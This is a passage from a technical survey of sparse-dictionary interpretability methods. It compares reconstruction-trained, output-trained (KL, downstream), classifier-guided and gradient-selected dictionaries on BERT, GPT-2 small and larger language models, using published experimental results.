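Later methods apply the same idea to the activations of text classifiers, where the difference between explaining everything and explaining what the network uses can be extreme. A classifier with $M$ classes has only $M$ logits, and raising them all equally doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so at any one input the matrix $J^\top F J$ from the formula for small errors has gain along at most $M-1$ independent directions. BERT, a 2018 Google model still commonly used as a base for classifiers, has 768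 numbers in each activation in its standard size. A small error matters along only one direction out of 768 if BERT sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and along only three if it sorts news into four topics.

Next-token prediction has no comparable limit, since GPT-2 small chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so all 768 of its directions could matter. The limit for classifiers comes from a formula that covers only small errors on one input at a time. Still, ten or twenty features might be enough for a four-way decision, whereas a dictionary trained on the KL divergence of a language model's predictions has to preserve much more.

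### HI-Concept

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, started from a problem with ConceptSHAP, a method from 2020 that finds concepts from which a classifier's predictions can be recovered. Removing one of these concepts often changed the predictions very little. Their own method, HI-Concept, measures how strongly an activation points along each of ten learned directions, sets weak values to zero, and uses a small two-layer network to rebuild the activation. Its loss has four parts:

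$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_e L_{\text{act}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{effect}} .$$

- $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions from the original activation and from the rebuilt one. This is a form of output loss, although Zhao and colleagues call it reconstruction loss.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ pulls each concept towards real examples and pushes the concepts away from one another.
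- $L_{\text{act}}$ is the mean squared error of the rebuilt activation.
- $L_{\text{effect}}$ is minus the change in the predictions when concepts are set to zero. Minimising it makes removal matter more.

The first and last terms can conflict, and training on both from the start usually gave low accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the effect term halfway through training and then train only the concept directions. They also don't apply the effect term to one "context concept", which holds information needed to rebuild the activation.

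The HI-Concept paper compared its method with ConceptSHAP, principal component analysis (PCA), k-means clustering and a type of variational autoencoder, on three classifiers and two datasets. For BERT on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, HI-Concept preserved 99.90% of the predicted labels, and removing one concept changed that figure by 10.54 percentage points on average. ConceptSHAP preserved 93.46%, with a change of 4.44 points. PCA's ten components together preserved 99.79%, but removing one changed the figure by only 0.01 points, so hardly any label depended on a single component.

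HI-Concept didn't do best on every measure or in every test. For BERT on film reviews, it preserved 94.53% of the labels, less than ConceptSHAP's 95.84% and k-means's 98.69%. For a small transformer on AG News, the variational autoencoder's concepts had slightly more effect on the predicted probabilities than HI-Concept's did, 0.049 against 0.045.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the terms of the loss one at a time, for BERT on AG News:

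| Loss | Labels preserved | Average change when one concept is removed |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 99.90% | 10.54 points |
| Without $L_{\text{effect}}$ | 99.92% | 2.95 points |
| Without $L_{\text{act}}$ | 93.46% | 6.11 points |
| Without $L_{\text{pred}}$ | 68.00% | 17.41 points |

In the bottom row, where too little else constrains the influence reward, the concepts have large effects, but on predictions that often differ from the classifier's own. Raising $\lambda_c$ has a milder version of this result, usually increasing the effects and preserving fewer labels. More surprisingly, in the third row, dropping the term for the activation itself made both measures worse, so in this case trying to explain everything in the activation helped the method explain the decision.

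### Large effects can come from merging features

An influence reward can favour one dictionary over another even when both have the same output loss. Suppose a classifier's score for "sports" is 10 and its next-highest score is 6. One dictionary divides the sports score among ten features that contribute one point each, so removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged. Another has a single feature that contributes all ten points, so removing it changes the label. Both preserve the same output, but an influence reward favours the second. The reward therefore has some effect on how a dictionary divides information, which output loss mostly lacks, but it pushes towards large units whether or not the network computes with them.

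In the HI-Concept experiments with BERT on AG News, five concepts had more effect on the decision than ten. Zhao and colleagues found that the best number of concepts was usually close to the number of classes, and near the output, most concepts corresponded to one label each. An explanation with one concept per label may have a very large effect on the decision but give the reader little more information than the label does.

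In a human study, four people picked the words in 100 news stories that they thought had caused the predicted label. HI-Concept gave those words an average impact score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This offers some reassurance about the concepts, but it measures agreement with human guesses about the cause, and a classifier may rely on words that no person would choose.

### ClassifSAE

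Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, built a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose. ClassifSAE is a TopK SAE with ten active features per sentence and twice as many features as the activation has numbers. A linear classifier, trained alongside it, reads only a small group of these features and tries to reproduce the language model's label. The remaining features help with reconstruction. The loss is

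$$L = 0.01\, L_{\text{SAE}} + L_{\text{class}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{sparse}} .$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the fraction of variance unexplained in the batch, plus a term that revives features that have stopped activating. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy between the linear classifier's answer and the language model's label. $L_{\text{sparse}}$ penalises any feature that is active on more than a tenth of the sentences in a batch, because some features had been active on a very large share of the sentences in these small datasets.

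This is nearly an ordinary SAE when $L_{\text{class}}$ has zero weight. If $L_{\text{SAE}}$ has zero weight instead, the decoder gets no training signal, leaving a small classifier trained to imitate a larger one.

Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on seven language models and four datasets, with 20 concepts each. For the ordinary SAE, they trained a separate linear classifier afterwards to pick out the relevant features. They then removed one feature at a time and counted how often the language model's label changed, using only the sentences on which that feature was active. These are some of the averages over the four datasets:

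| Language model | Ordinary SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0% | 9.9% | 29.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 4.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 9.0% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 11.6% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 16.0% | 17.6% | 7.3% |

The added classifier made a large difference for the smaller models and almost none for Mistral and Llama. Size may not be the reason, since the researchers fine-tuned the smaller models but adapted Mistral and Llama by training only a prompt. ClassifSAE still preserved more labels than the ordinary SAE on both, including 96.4% against 88.9% on Llama.

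HI-Concept usually had the largest effects, as expected, since it is trained to produce them. But its concepts were active on 39 to 62% of sentences, compared with 8 to 10% for ClassifSAE. The sentences that activated a ClassifSAE feature were also more alike in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. On BERT, the standardised similarity was 0.45 for ClassifSAE, 0.18 for HI-Concept and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. ClassifSAE's features for technology news included one about corporations and another about cybersecurity and spam, so the classifier term had not reduced everything to one feature per label.

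ClassifSAE also trains faster than HI-Concept. On Llama and AG News it took 14 minutes, while HI-Concept took 84 because it has to run the language model's later layers repeatedly. ClassifSAE replaces those layers with its linear classifier. But this means training rewards a feature for predicting the label even if the later layers get their information from somewhere else. The removal tests can catch such features because they use the real layers.

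### Keeping both kinds of feature and labelling them

Instead of choosing between the two goals, a dictionary can explain everything and mark which features the network uses. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do this in full. ClassifSAE does it in part, since it learns both kinds of feature but Le Bail and colleagues discard those outside the classifier's group before evaluating it. For BERT, they discard about 1,500 features without checking any of them for meaning. An auditor who wanted to know what else the model had learned would have to start with those features.

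The labels hold only for one decision. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, show how much this can matter, although their network estimates the direction a neutrino came from instead of choosing a class. Its input is light signals from a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained an ordinary SAE on the network's final activations and found features for physical properties such as the brightness of an event and the quality of the signal. The SAE's reconstruction explained 99.4% of the variance and changed the estimated direction by only 0.65 degrees on average.

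Removing the physical features, singly or in families, barely changed the estimated direction, which depended mostly on one axis with no simple physical meaning. By the standard of this task, the features that people could name were unused. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new output on the same activations to predict the size of the directional error. This output did depend on the brightness and quality features. When they used it to select the most reliable fifth of events, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected by the best single detector measurement.

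A dictionary trained only to preserve the direction would probably have dropped those features. The new output's success shows that "unused" described only the first output, and that the information it didn't use could help someone with a different question. It doesn't show that the original network relied on brightness, because the new output was trained to find whatever predicts error.

A generative model also needs more capacity to both describe everything and isolate what influences the decision. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' clothing experiment, a model with eight filters per layer could not do both well, but one with 64 filters per layer and about 27 times as many parameters could.

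Training a dictionary on reconstruction alone and adding the labels later, as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did, takes fewer resources. SAEfarer, a method in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also learns its concepts without labels before using them to study a classifier. Researchers can then use one dictionary for several outputs. But the influence on a decision may be spread over many features, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. Le Bail and colleagues saw this with Pythia-1B on AG News. Removing a few of the ordinary SAE's features for a class did less damage than removing the same share of ClassifSAE's, but removing all the features for that class did about the same damage in both. Labels added afterwards are therefore more reliable when researchers test groups of related features as well as single ones.

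## End-to-end dictionaries in GPT-2 small

Dictionaries preserve a classifier's predictions more easily than a language model's. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and others trained sparse "codebooks" on a network's output, but they had to retrain the network as well to get adequate performance. In 2024, Braun and colleagues ran the first full test of output-trained dictionaries, which they call end-to-end dictionaries, on a language model. They froze GPT-2 small and trained only the dictionary, so its features describe the original network.

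Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty in this experiment, whereas many later dictionaries use TopK or JumpReLU. Their comparison is still useful because they measured what each kind of dictionary lost, while most later work on output training reports only how well the dictionaries score.

### Three losses

The experiment compared three kinds of dictionary with the same encoder, decoder and L1 penalty. Let $x$ be the activation at the dictionary's own layer and $x_k$ the activation at a later layer $k$. A hat marks the value when the network runs on the dictionary's version of $x$. The three losses are

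$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \varphi \sum_i f_i ,$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL} + \varphi \sum_i f_i ,$$

$$L_{\text{downstream}} = \mathrm{KL} + \varphi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{k} \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2 .$$

KL is the divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions with the dictionary in place, $n$ is the number of later layers, and $\varphi$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the other terms.

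The local loss trains an ordinary dictionary to reconstruct the activation. The KL-only loss has no term for the activation, so the dictionary can return any vector that later layers turn into the right predictions. The downstream loss adds a penalty for errors at every later layer, but not at the dictionary's own layer. Braun and colleagues hoped this would keep the later computation close to the original while letting the dictionary drop features that later layers don't need.

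Their main experiments used the residual stream as it enters layer 6, halfway through the network. Each dictionary had 46,080 features, 60 for every number in the activation. The dictionaries were each trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers chose most of the settings to suit the local dictionary and reused them for the other two, which probably favoured the local one.

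### The same output with fewer features

GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 on the test passages. Braun and colleagues picked one dictionary of each kind that raised this by a similar amount:

| Dictionary at layer 6 | L0 | Live features | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The KL-only dictionary needed 40% as many active features as the local one. The downstream dictionary needed 53% as many and did slightly less damage.

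The comparison can also run the other way, with L0 held equal. For L0 between 50 and 300 at layer 6, both output-trained dictionaries had less than 45% of the local dictionary's added cross-entropy. These are the figures for individual dictionaries with roughly similar L0, which appears in brackets:

| Layer | Local | KL-only | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
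| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The advantage was smaller at layer 10, where the output-trained dictionaries added about two thirds as much loss as the local one. KL-only training also did clearly better than local training on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories.

Braun and colleagues enlarged their local dictionary from 60 to 100 features per activation dimension and, separately, doubled the training data. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and added loss, so the gap remained. This makes sense if the main shortage is of active features, because even a dictionary with room for every direction can use only some of them for a given token.

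The counts of live features are weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues called a feature live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens. They found that raising the learning rate lowered this count for every kind of dictionary while barely worsening the other measures. At layer 6, the downstream dictionary had much larger gradients in training than the local one, which may explain part of the difference between 15,000 and 26,000 live features.

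Output training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, because each step runs the rest of the network and passes gradients back through it. At layer 2, KL-only training took 12 hours 24 minutes and local training took 3 hours 45 minutes. At layer 10, with fewer layers left to run, the times were 10 hours 12 minutes and 5 hours 19 minutes. Much of this extra time may be avoidable, since *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports similar gains from a short period of output training at the end of ordinary training.

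### What the local dictionary did with its extra features

The local dictionary seems to have split more of its features into several narrower ones. Split features tend to point in similar directions, so Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.166 higher for the local dictionary than for the KL-only one, and 0.04 higher than for the downstream one.

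They also mapped the local and downstream features at layer 6 with UMAP, which places similar directions close together in two dimensions, and read through the features in several regions. In one region, each downstream feature responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The local dictionary had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by", "directed by" and "step-by-step". Distinctions like these reduce squared error, but they reduce output loss only if they improve the predictions.

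Other regions had a similar imbalance. One region, which seemed to hold mostly features for positions late in a passage, had 91 local features and 18 downstream ones. Another, with features that predict words such as "However" and "Moreover" at the start of a new idea, had 67 local and 3 downstream, although a nearby region with much the same content had 8 local and 19 downstream. In a region mainly for the marker that separates documents, the downstream dictionary had 48 features and the local one had 2, so the downstream dictionary was not just a pruned copy of the local one. Because the researchers chose the regions by eye, these counts illustrate the differences between the dictionaries but do not measure how common those differences are.

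To check whether the downstream dictionary's features were still interpretable, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write explanations for about 200 features per dictionary. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanations to predict when the features would be active. When the local and downstream dictionaries had similar L0, their average scores differed by at most 0.03 at layers 2, 6 and 10, well within the margin of error. When they had similar added loss, the downstream features scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10.

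The higher scores may be due more to sparsity than to the training goal, since they appeared only when the downstream dictionary had about half as many active features. The experiments on random transformers also showed that scores of this kind can't establish that a network computes with the features. The scores do suggest that the downstream dictionary's features were no harder to understand, even with so many fewer active. The published comparison doesn't include the KL-only dictionary.

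### Different routes to the same output

The KL-only dictionary used the fewest active features. It preserved GPT-2's predictions about as well as the local dictionary did, but it moved the activations at every later layer much further from their original values.

This could happen if a feature acts through a pathway that the network uses for something else. Suppose later layers make "Paris" more likely when they read either of two directions, one for capital cities and one for French art. A dictionary could represent "the capital of France" with the French art direction and get the same prediction. KL divergence would be zero, but a circuit mapper who followed the feature through later layers would describe steps that did not happen in the original network. Braun and colleagues trained the downstream dictionary as well because of this possibility.

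Large errors at later layers do not prove that the KL-only dictionary did this, because some of the error is a difference in size. They measured the length of each reconstruction as a share of the original activation's length. The averages below leave out the first token of each passage, which behaves differently:

| Layer | Local | KL-only | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 67% | 74% |
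| 6 | 92% | 31% | 56% |
| 10 | 91% | 15% | 32% |

Shrinking an activation this much would be disastrous for reconstruction loss, but GPT-2 can hide it from output loss. Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation centres the activation and rescales it to a standard size. For any positive number $c$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(c\,x) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x).$$

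The L1 penalty pushes feature strengths down during training. Decoder directions have length one, so halving every feature's strength halves the penalty, and it may have little effect on the next layer.

Normalisation only partly hides the change, because it rescales the copy of the activation that a layer reads but leaves the residual stream at its reduced size. The layer then adds an output of about the usual size to a stream that is too small. If the stream has 31% of its normal length, the output counts for about 3.2 times as much relative to what was already there, and every later layer reads a different mixture. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the output-trained dictionaries explained much more of the variance, but the overall pattern remained. At their own layer, both output-trained dictionaries also reproduced the activation's direction less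 accurately than the local dictionary, though with far fewer active features.

Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text, also changed the KL-only dictionary's features a lot, even though both versions reproduced the output about equally well. Two local dictionaries with different seeds were much more alike, and so were two downstream ones.

The squared gain in the small-error formula may explain why. If later layers hardly respond to some direction, adding a little of that direction to a feature hardly changes the output loss. KL-only training doesn't correct the addition, so where the feature ends up depends partly on where it started. Reconstruction loss removes this freedom because it penalises errors in every direction.

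Later work suggests that local dictionaries are less stable than they seemed in 2024. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs with identical training can learn different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same SAE twice on the same data and model might yield different concepts. The GPT-2 result is therefore better read as showing that KL-only dictionaries were less stable than local ones, not that reconstruction makes a dictionary stable.

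### What reconstruction at later layers puts back

Adding the downstream loss fixed much of this. At later layers, the resulting dictionary's reconstruction errors were extremely close to the local dictionary's, and its features were similar from one seed to the next. At layer 6, it used more active features than the KL-only dictionary but far fewer than the local one.

Errors at later layers constrain the features so strongly partly because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If the dictionary makes an error $e$ at its own layer $l$, and $m_j$ is what layer $j$ adds, the error at a later layer $k$ is

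$$x_k - \hat{x}_k = e + \sum_{j=l}^{k-1} (m_j - \hat{m}_j).$$

If $e$ lies along a direction that later layers don't use, their outputs don't change, so the sum is zero and $e$ reaches layer $k$ unchanged. KL divergence gives this error no weight, but the downstream loss counts its full squared length at every later layer. This penalty determines many of the choices that KL-only training leaves to the random seed.

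The same term can bring back features that the network doesn't use. Omitting the reconstruction error at the dictionary's own layer was meant to let the dictionary drop such features, but an unused direction in the residual stream persists in later activations unless a later layer removes it. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that the downstream loss may encourage less functionally important features. Their layer 6 results suggest that the dictionary could still drop some of them, because the downstream dictionary reconstructed that layer's activations less well than the local one did, even though the two had similar errors at later layers.

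Many downstream features closely matched a feature in the local dictionary, while a separate group pointed in very different directions. On average, the KL-only features were less similar to the local ones than the downstream features were.

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the downstream loss penalizes errors in reconstructing later activations. Braun and colleagues set it to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but to 0.05 at layer 10, while keeping the weight on KL divergence the same. The direct penalty for these errors was therefore much weaker for the layer-10 dictionary, although the raw coefficients are not perfectly comparable because activations differ in size from layer to layer.

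### A direction in layer 10 that hardly affects the output

Layer 10 has the clearest case of information that one dictionary kept and the other mostly lost. On a map of the layer's features from both dictionaries, Braun and colleagues found a region with 593 features from the local dictionary and only 2 from the downstream one. The 593 all pointed partly away from the top principal component, the direction in which the original activations varied most. Some made sense individually, but they had no common meaning.

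This component is almost exactly the direction of the unusually large activations at the first token of each passage. Along it, the first token has a very large value, the document separator has a smaller but still unusual one, and the remaining tokens cluster together elsewhere. Even a modest relative error along such a direction can add a lot to the reconstruction loss.

The researchers tested how well each dictionary preserved the direction by correlating the activations' values along it before and after reconstruction. For the downstream dictionary, the correlation was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at the others. At 0.262, a straight-line fit from the original values would explain only about 7% of the variation in the reconstructed ones. The local dictionary preserved the direction faithfully.

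The low correlation alone can't distinguish a harmless omission from a serious failure. Braun and colleagues therefore changed the direction in the original network, without using either dictionary. For every token after the first, they replaced the activation's value along the direction with the value from a token in another passage, also after the first:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - P x_i + P x'_j .$$

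Here $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction, $x_i$ is the activation at position $i$, and $x'_j$ is the activation at position $j$ of the other passage. Replacing the value this way is called resample ablation. Because the new value comes from real text, the test avoids giving the network a value far outside its normal range, which setting the value to zero might do.

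The replacement changed GPT-2's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01. The same test had a larger effect for each of the other directions among the first 30 principal components. For comparison, the local dictionary at this layer raised cross-entropy by 0.122.

This direction is a real counterpart to direction A in the two-direction example. It has more variance than any other direction, but its exact value after the first token barely affects GPT-2's predictions. The local dictionary kept it, as squared error requires, while the downstream dictionary kept the part at the first token and discarded most of the rest.

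The downstream dictionary may still represent the concepts behind the 593 local features, because the map groups features by direction. A concept in the local region could appear elsewhere in the downstream dictionary without the component that points away from the top direction. Braun and colleagues suggest that ignoring this component let the dictionary avoid a cluster of features whose directions it had shifted. It isn't clear how much the 593 features contributed to the local dictionary's higher L0, which was 162.7, compared with 70.2 for a downstream dictionary with similar added loss. They were less than 2% of the local dictionary's 33,000 live features at layer 10, but they could have contributed a lot if they were active often.

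The divergence of 0.01 is also an average. A divergence of 2 on one token in every 200, and none on the others, would give the same average. Document markers are an obvious place to look for such an effect, because they are rare and have unusual values along this direction. The test used ordinary web text, so an auditor can conclude only that the direction's exact value mattered little there. A circuit mapper studying ordinary predictions loses very little by ignoring it.

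### Whether the measure should become the target

Braun and colleagues respond to the concern about Goodhart's law by saying that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. This is a persuasive reason to care about output loss, but a less persuasive defence of training on output loss alone. The KL-only dictionary had the best L0 for its added cross-entropy at layer 6, but it did worst at matching later activations, on similarity between seeds and on the length of its reconstructions. Its training loss included none of these three checks, which revealed problems that the output measure had missed.

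The downstream loss is a sensible response, but it makes another of these checks a training target. Researchers can use errors at later layers as a sign that a KL-only dictionary may be taking a different route through the network. These errors are weaker evidence about a downstream dictionary, because it was explicitly trained to reduce them. Researchers then need other evidence, such as whether the same features appear with another seed, or whether changing a feature has the expected effect on intermediate steps as well as on the output.

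Going back to reconstruction loss would not avoid the problem, because reconstruction is also a proxy for what researchers want. The local dictionary minimised that loss by using features to represent a direction with almost no influence on the output. Local training leaves the output available as an independent test, which is why Bricken and colleagues kept it out of their loss. This helps researchers check a dictionary, but it doesn't make the dictionary better.

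The disagreement is about what an explanation of performance has to include. KL-only training does very well if the explanation only has to predict the output from a few features. If it also has to describe how the network computes that output, training on output loss alone is not enough, and Braun and colleagues effectively accept this by adding the downstream terms.

### Tests on larger models

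Later researchers have repeated the basic comparison on larger models, usually as a baseline for their own methods. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) compares KL-only and reconstruction-trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both kinds use TopK with 64 active features, so differences in sparsity can't explain the results.

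On Gemma, the reconstruction-trained dictionary reached a cross-entropy of 2.60 after 59 hours and never reached 2.59. The KL-only dictionary reached 2.60 after 37 hours and 2.57 after 243. On Llama, the KL-only dictionary reached 2.73 after 96 hours and eventually about 2.67, while the reconstruction-trained dictionary never reached 2.73. Output training is slower per token, but by these figures it can reach a given output loss sooner.

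Chen and colleagues instead proposed leaving a reconstruction-trained dictionary unchanged and making small changes to the network around it. On Gemma, this reached 2.57 in 12 hours of total training. This is a drawback for interpretability because the dictionary then works best with a slightly altered network, and an auditor usually wants to explain the original.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) made a broader comparison in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They rebuilt several kinds of dictionary in one codebase and tested them on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B. The end-to-end dictionaries had lower output KL divergence than the reconstruction-trained ones on all eight. On GPT-2 small, the divergence was 0.058 for end-to-end dictionaries and 0.087 for TopK dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. The corresponding values were 0.049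 and 0.080 on Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.046 and 0.076 on Gemma-2-2B.

Their ablation results support the same conclusion. On Gemma, removing the strongest active features raised the divergence by an average of 0.205 with the end-to-end dictionaries and 0.122 with the TopK ones, so the output depended more on the end-to-end dictionaries' strongest features. However, the extra training time was larger than in GPT-2 small. An end-to-end dictionary for Gemma took 50.0 hours to train, about six times the 8.2 hours for an ordinary SAE.

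These two papers are good evidence that the efficiency gain isn't specific to GPT-2 small or to the L1 penalty. They provide much less evidence about the drawbacks. Kaneko and colleagues averaged their scores over five seeds but didn't test whether different seeds produced the same features, and neither paper tested for directions like the one in layer 10.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a drawback that Braun and colleagues had not measured. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 144 million tokens of web text. Some were trained to minimise reconstruction error and others to minimise KL divergence, either on the tokens the dictionary had encoded or on the tokens that followed. Besides the usual interpretability scores, they measured coverage by testing whether any single feature could identify a fact about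 the user, such as whether they were married or divorced.

Both KL-trained versions stopped becoming more interpretable at about 72 million tokens, and their coverage fell as training continued. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 50 helped the reconstruction-trained dictionaries substantially but the KL-trained ones much less. Huang and colleagues suggest that KL divergence may be too easy to minimise, so training runs out of useful signal sooner.

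The fall in coverage could also come from the training goal. A person's marital status rarely determines the next word of a web page, so training a dictionary only to preserve those predictions does little to reward a feature for marital status, even if the information would matter in a conversation. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their training runs were short. Their largest run used about a third as many tokens as Braun and colleagues' main runs, and 7% of the two billion that Chen and colleagues used on Gemma.

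## Two ways to add output information to a reconstruction-trained dictionary

Two later methods still train for reconstruction but use the network's output less than end-to-end training does. Gradient SAEs use the output only to choose which features are active. Adam Karvonen's method trains on reconstruction alone for most of the run and adds KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens.

### Choosing features by their effect on the loss

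A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features for each activation, so it tends to drop weak features even if later layers respond strongly to them. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) changes the selection rule to make such features more likely to be kept.

They run the network on a passage, measure its cross-entropy $L$, and pass the gradient back to the dictionary's layer. This gives $\nabla_x L$, the slope of the loss with respect to every number in the activation. The dot product of this gradient with a feature's direction $d_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves along that direction. Multiplying the rate by the feature's strength $z_i$ gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if the feature were absent. Each feature then gets a score that combines its strength with this estimate,

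$$s_i = z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x L \rvert ,$$

and the SAE keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores. The decoder still uses the original strengths $z_i$, and training still minimises squared reconstruction error.

Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. This large value offsets the very small slopes. For the groups of features they sampled, the average slope was 0.00002 to 0.00003, so a typical score is 3 to 4 times the feature's strength. If there is room for only one feature, one with a strength of 4 and a slope of 0.00003 (score 16) is chosen over one with a strength of 10 and a slope of zero (score 10).

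The rule affects learning because training updates only the selected features. The decoder has to rebuild the activation from features that matter to the loss, and the encoder gets better at detecting those features. Putting the gradients directly into the training loss is a more obvious approach, but Olmo and colleagues found it unstable and computationally intensive.

The score is related to the squared gain in the small-error formula. For a single prediction, the gradient is $J^\top(p-y)$, where $y$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. Averaging the squared slope along a direction $v$ over next tokens drawn from the network's own predictions gives

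$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(v^\top J^\top (p-y))^2\big] = v^\top J^\top F J\, v ,$$

which is exactly the squared gain. Real text supplies only one next token at each position, so a gradient SAE works from a single noisy sample of the gain. If a direction only moves probability from one wrong token to another, its slope is zero, although KL divergence would register the change.

This also means that the text after a token can change which features are active on it, even when the activation is the same. This makes it awkward to monitor a model as it writes, since the next token doesn't exist yet.

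### Modest gains in fidelity, larger ones in steering

Before training any dictionaries, Olmo and colleagues tested whether the length of an error predicts its effect. They added random vectors to activations and found only a weak correlation between a vector's length and the change in loss. A perturbation's effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The gradient's estimate was generally a better predictor, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

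Most of their dictionaries had 15,360 features and were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. At the same L0, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs and increased the model's cross-entropy loss slightly less, mostly when more features were active. They also improved more as the dictionary grew. With 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAE's features were dead (inactive for five batches in a row), compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end dictionary. Gradient SAEs also increased loss less than TopK SAEs on the larger versions of GPT-2. The training runs were short, at about 14 million tokens, roughly 3% of what Braun and colleagues used for each dictionary.

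The most striking result came from steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activation to shift the model's output in a particular way. For each feature, the researchers listed the tokens that score highest when the network's final matrix is applied to the feature's direction. They then added the direction and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The average increase was over five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and the probability of other tokens rose less.

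Because selecting features for their influence could raise the average effect by producing a few very strong ones, Olmo and colleagues compared the most influential features in both dictionaries. These had similar effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing to their associated tokens.

That is reasonable evidence, but the test is narrow. It looks up a feature's tokens with the final matrix, skipping the layers in between, so a feature that works through those layers may look ineffective. Chen and colleagues chose not to use the test because it doesn't follow published best practice for steering, which is to also measure the likelihood of whole texts that do or don't fit the intended behaviour.

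Three raters, who did not know which dictionary a feature came from, judged gradient and TopK features to be about equally interpretable and end-to-end features slightly less so. However, gradient features were more similar to their nearest neighbours than TopK or end-to-end features were to theirs. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, this similarity was a sign of feature splitting. Here, the features with the closest neighbours also lay along directions with steeper slopes, so the gradient SAE may be dividing the influential directions more finely. Olmo and colleagues left open whether that is a problem.

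### What the gradient misses

The gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but removing a feature can be a large one. Suppose the network is choosing between two tokens, and a feature of strength 10 raises the right token's logit by 10. Without the feature, the two tokens are tied. With it, the network gives the right token a probability of 99.995%, so the loss is almost flat. The gradient predicts that removing the feature would add 0.00045 to the loss, but removing it would add 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. A feature can therefore get a low score because its effect on the output is so large.

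Olmo and colleagues raise a related concern about activation plateaus, regions where a network barely reacts to small changes but does react to larger ones. Higher-order derivatives might help, but the team didn't see an efficient way to include them.

Researchers can also use the gradient to rank features after training, without changing the dictionary. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) does this and finds that many strongly active features have small gradients. On the task tested, about 103 features were active per example, and masking the lowest-ranked ones hardly reduced performance, whether the ranking used the gradient or activation strength alone.

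### Adding KL divergence at the end

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen takes an ordinary reconstruction-trained dictionary and fine-tunes it on a mixture of both losses. If $R = \lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert^2$ is the reconstruction loss, the combined loss is

$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{R}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}} .$$

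The ratio of reconstruction loss to KL divergence ranged from about 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. Karvonen therefore recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms are equal. If $R$ is 100 and KL is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 500 and the total is 100. The total stays close to $R$, so a sparsity penalty tuned for reconstruction training remains about the right size.

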